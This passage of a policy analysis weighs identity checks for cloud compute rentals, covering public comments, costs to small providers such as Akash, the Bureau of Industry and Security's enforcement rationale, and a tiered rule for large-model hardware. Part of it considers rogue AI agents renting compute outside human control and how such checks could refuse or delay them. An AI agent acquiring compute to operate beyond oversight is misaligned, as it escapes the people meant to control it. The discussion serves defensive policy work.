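The department received 21 comments on its first request for views in 2021. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, but many worried about the cost. Some thought that skilled criminals would evade the checks. Others warned that the power to restrict certain foreign customers would drive business to cloud companies abroad, which would hurt American sellers without reducing criminals' access to computing.

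Identity checks would take the largest share of revenue from small rentals. Akash earned about $6 per new lease in early 2026, so a check that cost $1.50 would take a quarter of the revenue from a customer who rented once. Large companies can spread the cost over years of business with the same customer, so a uniform rule could push small providers out and leave the market more concentrated. Kembery raises a related concern that too much regulation could entrench the power and values of a few actors.

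Identity checks can be useful even if they don't stop every criminal, because the records can help police find the person responsible for an attack and connect several attacks to the same customer. This is the Bureau of Industry and Security's main argument for the checks. It is much stronger for human criminals than for a rogue agent, which has no legal identity to record and cannot be arrested. For an agent, the benefit comes almost entirely from refusing or delaying the rental.

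That favours a narrower rule, with strict checks for servers that can run the largest models and light checks for everything else. Most people who rent a single gaming card or a few dollars' worth of processing would avoid the strict checks, which would still cover the hardware that a large population of capable agents would need. Regulators would have to revise the boundary as smaller models improved, and each revision would subject more lawful customers to the strict checks.
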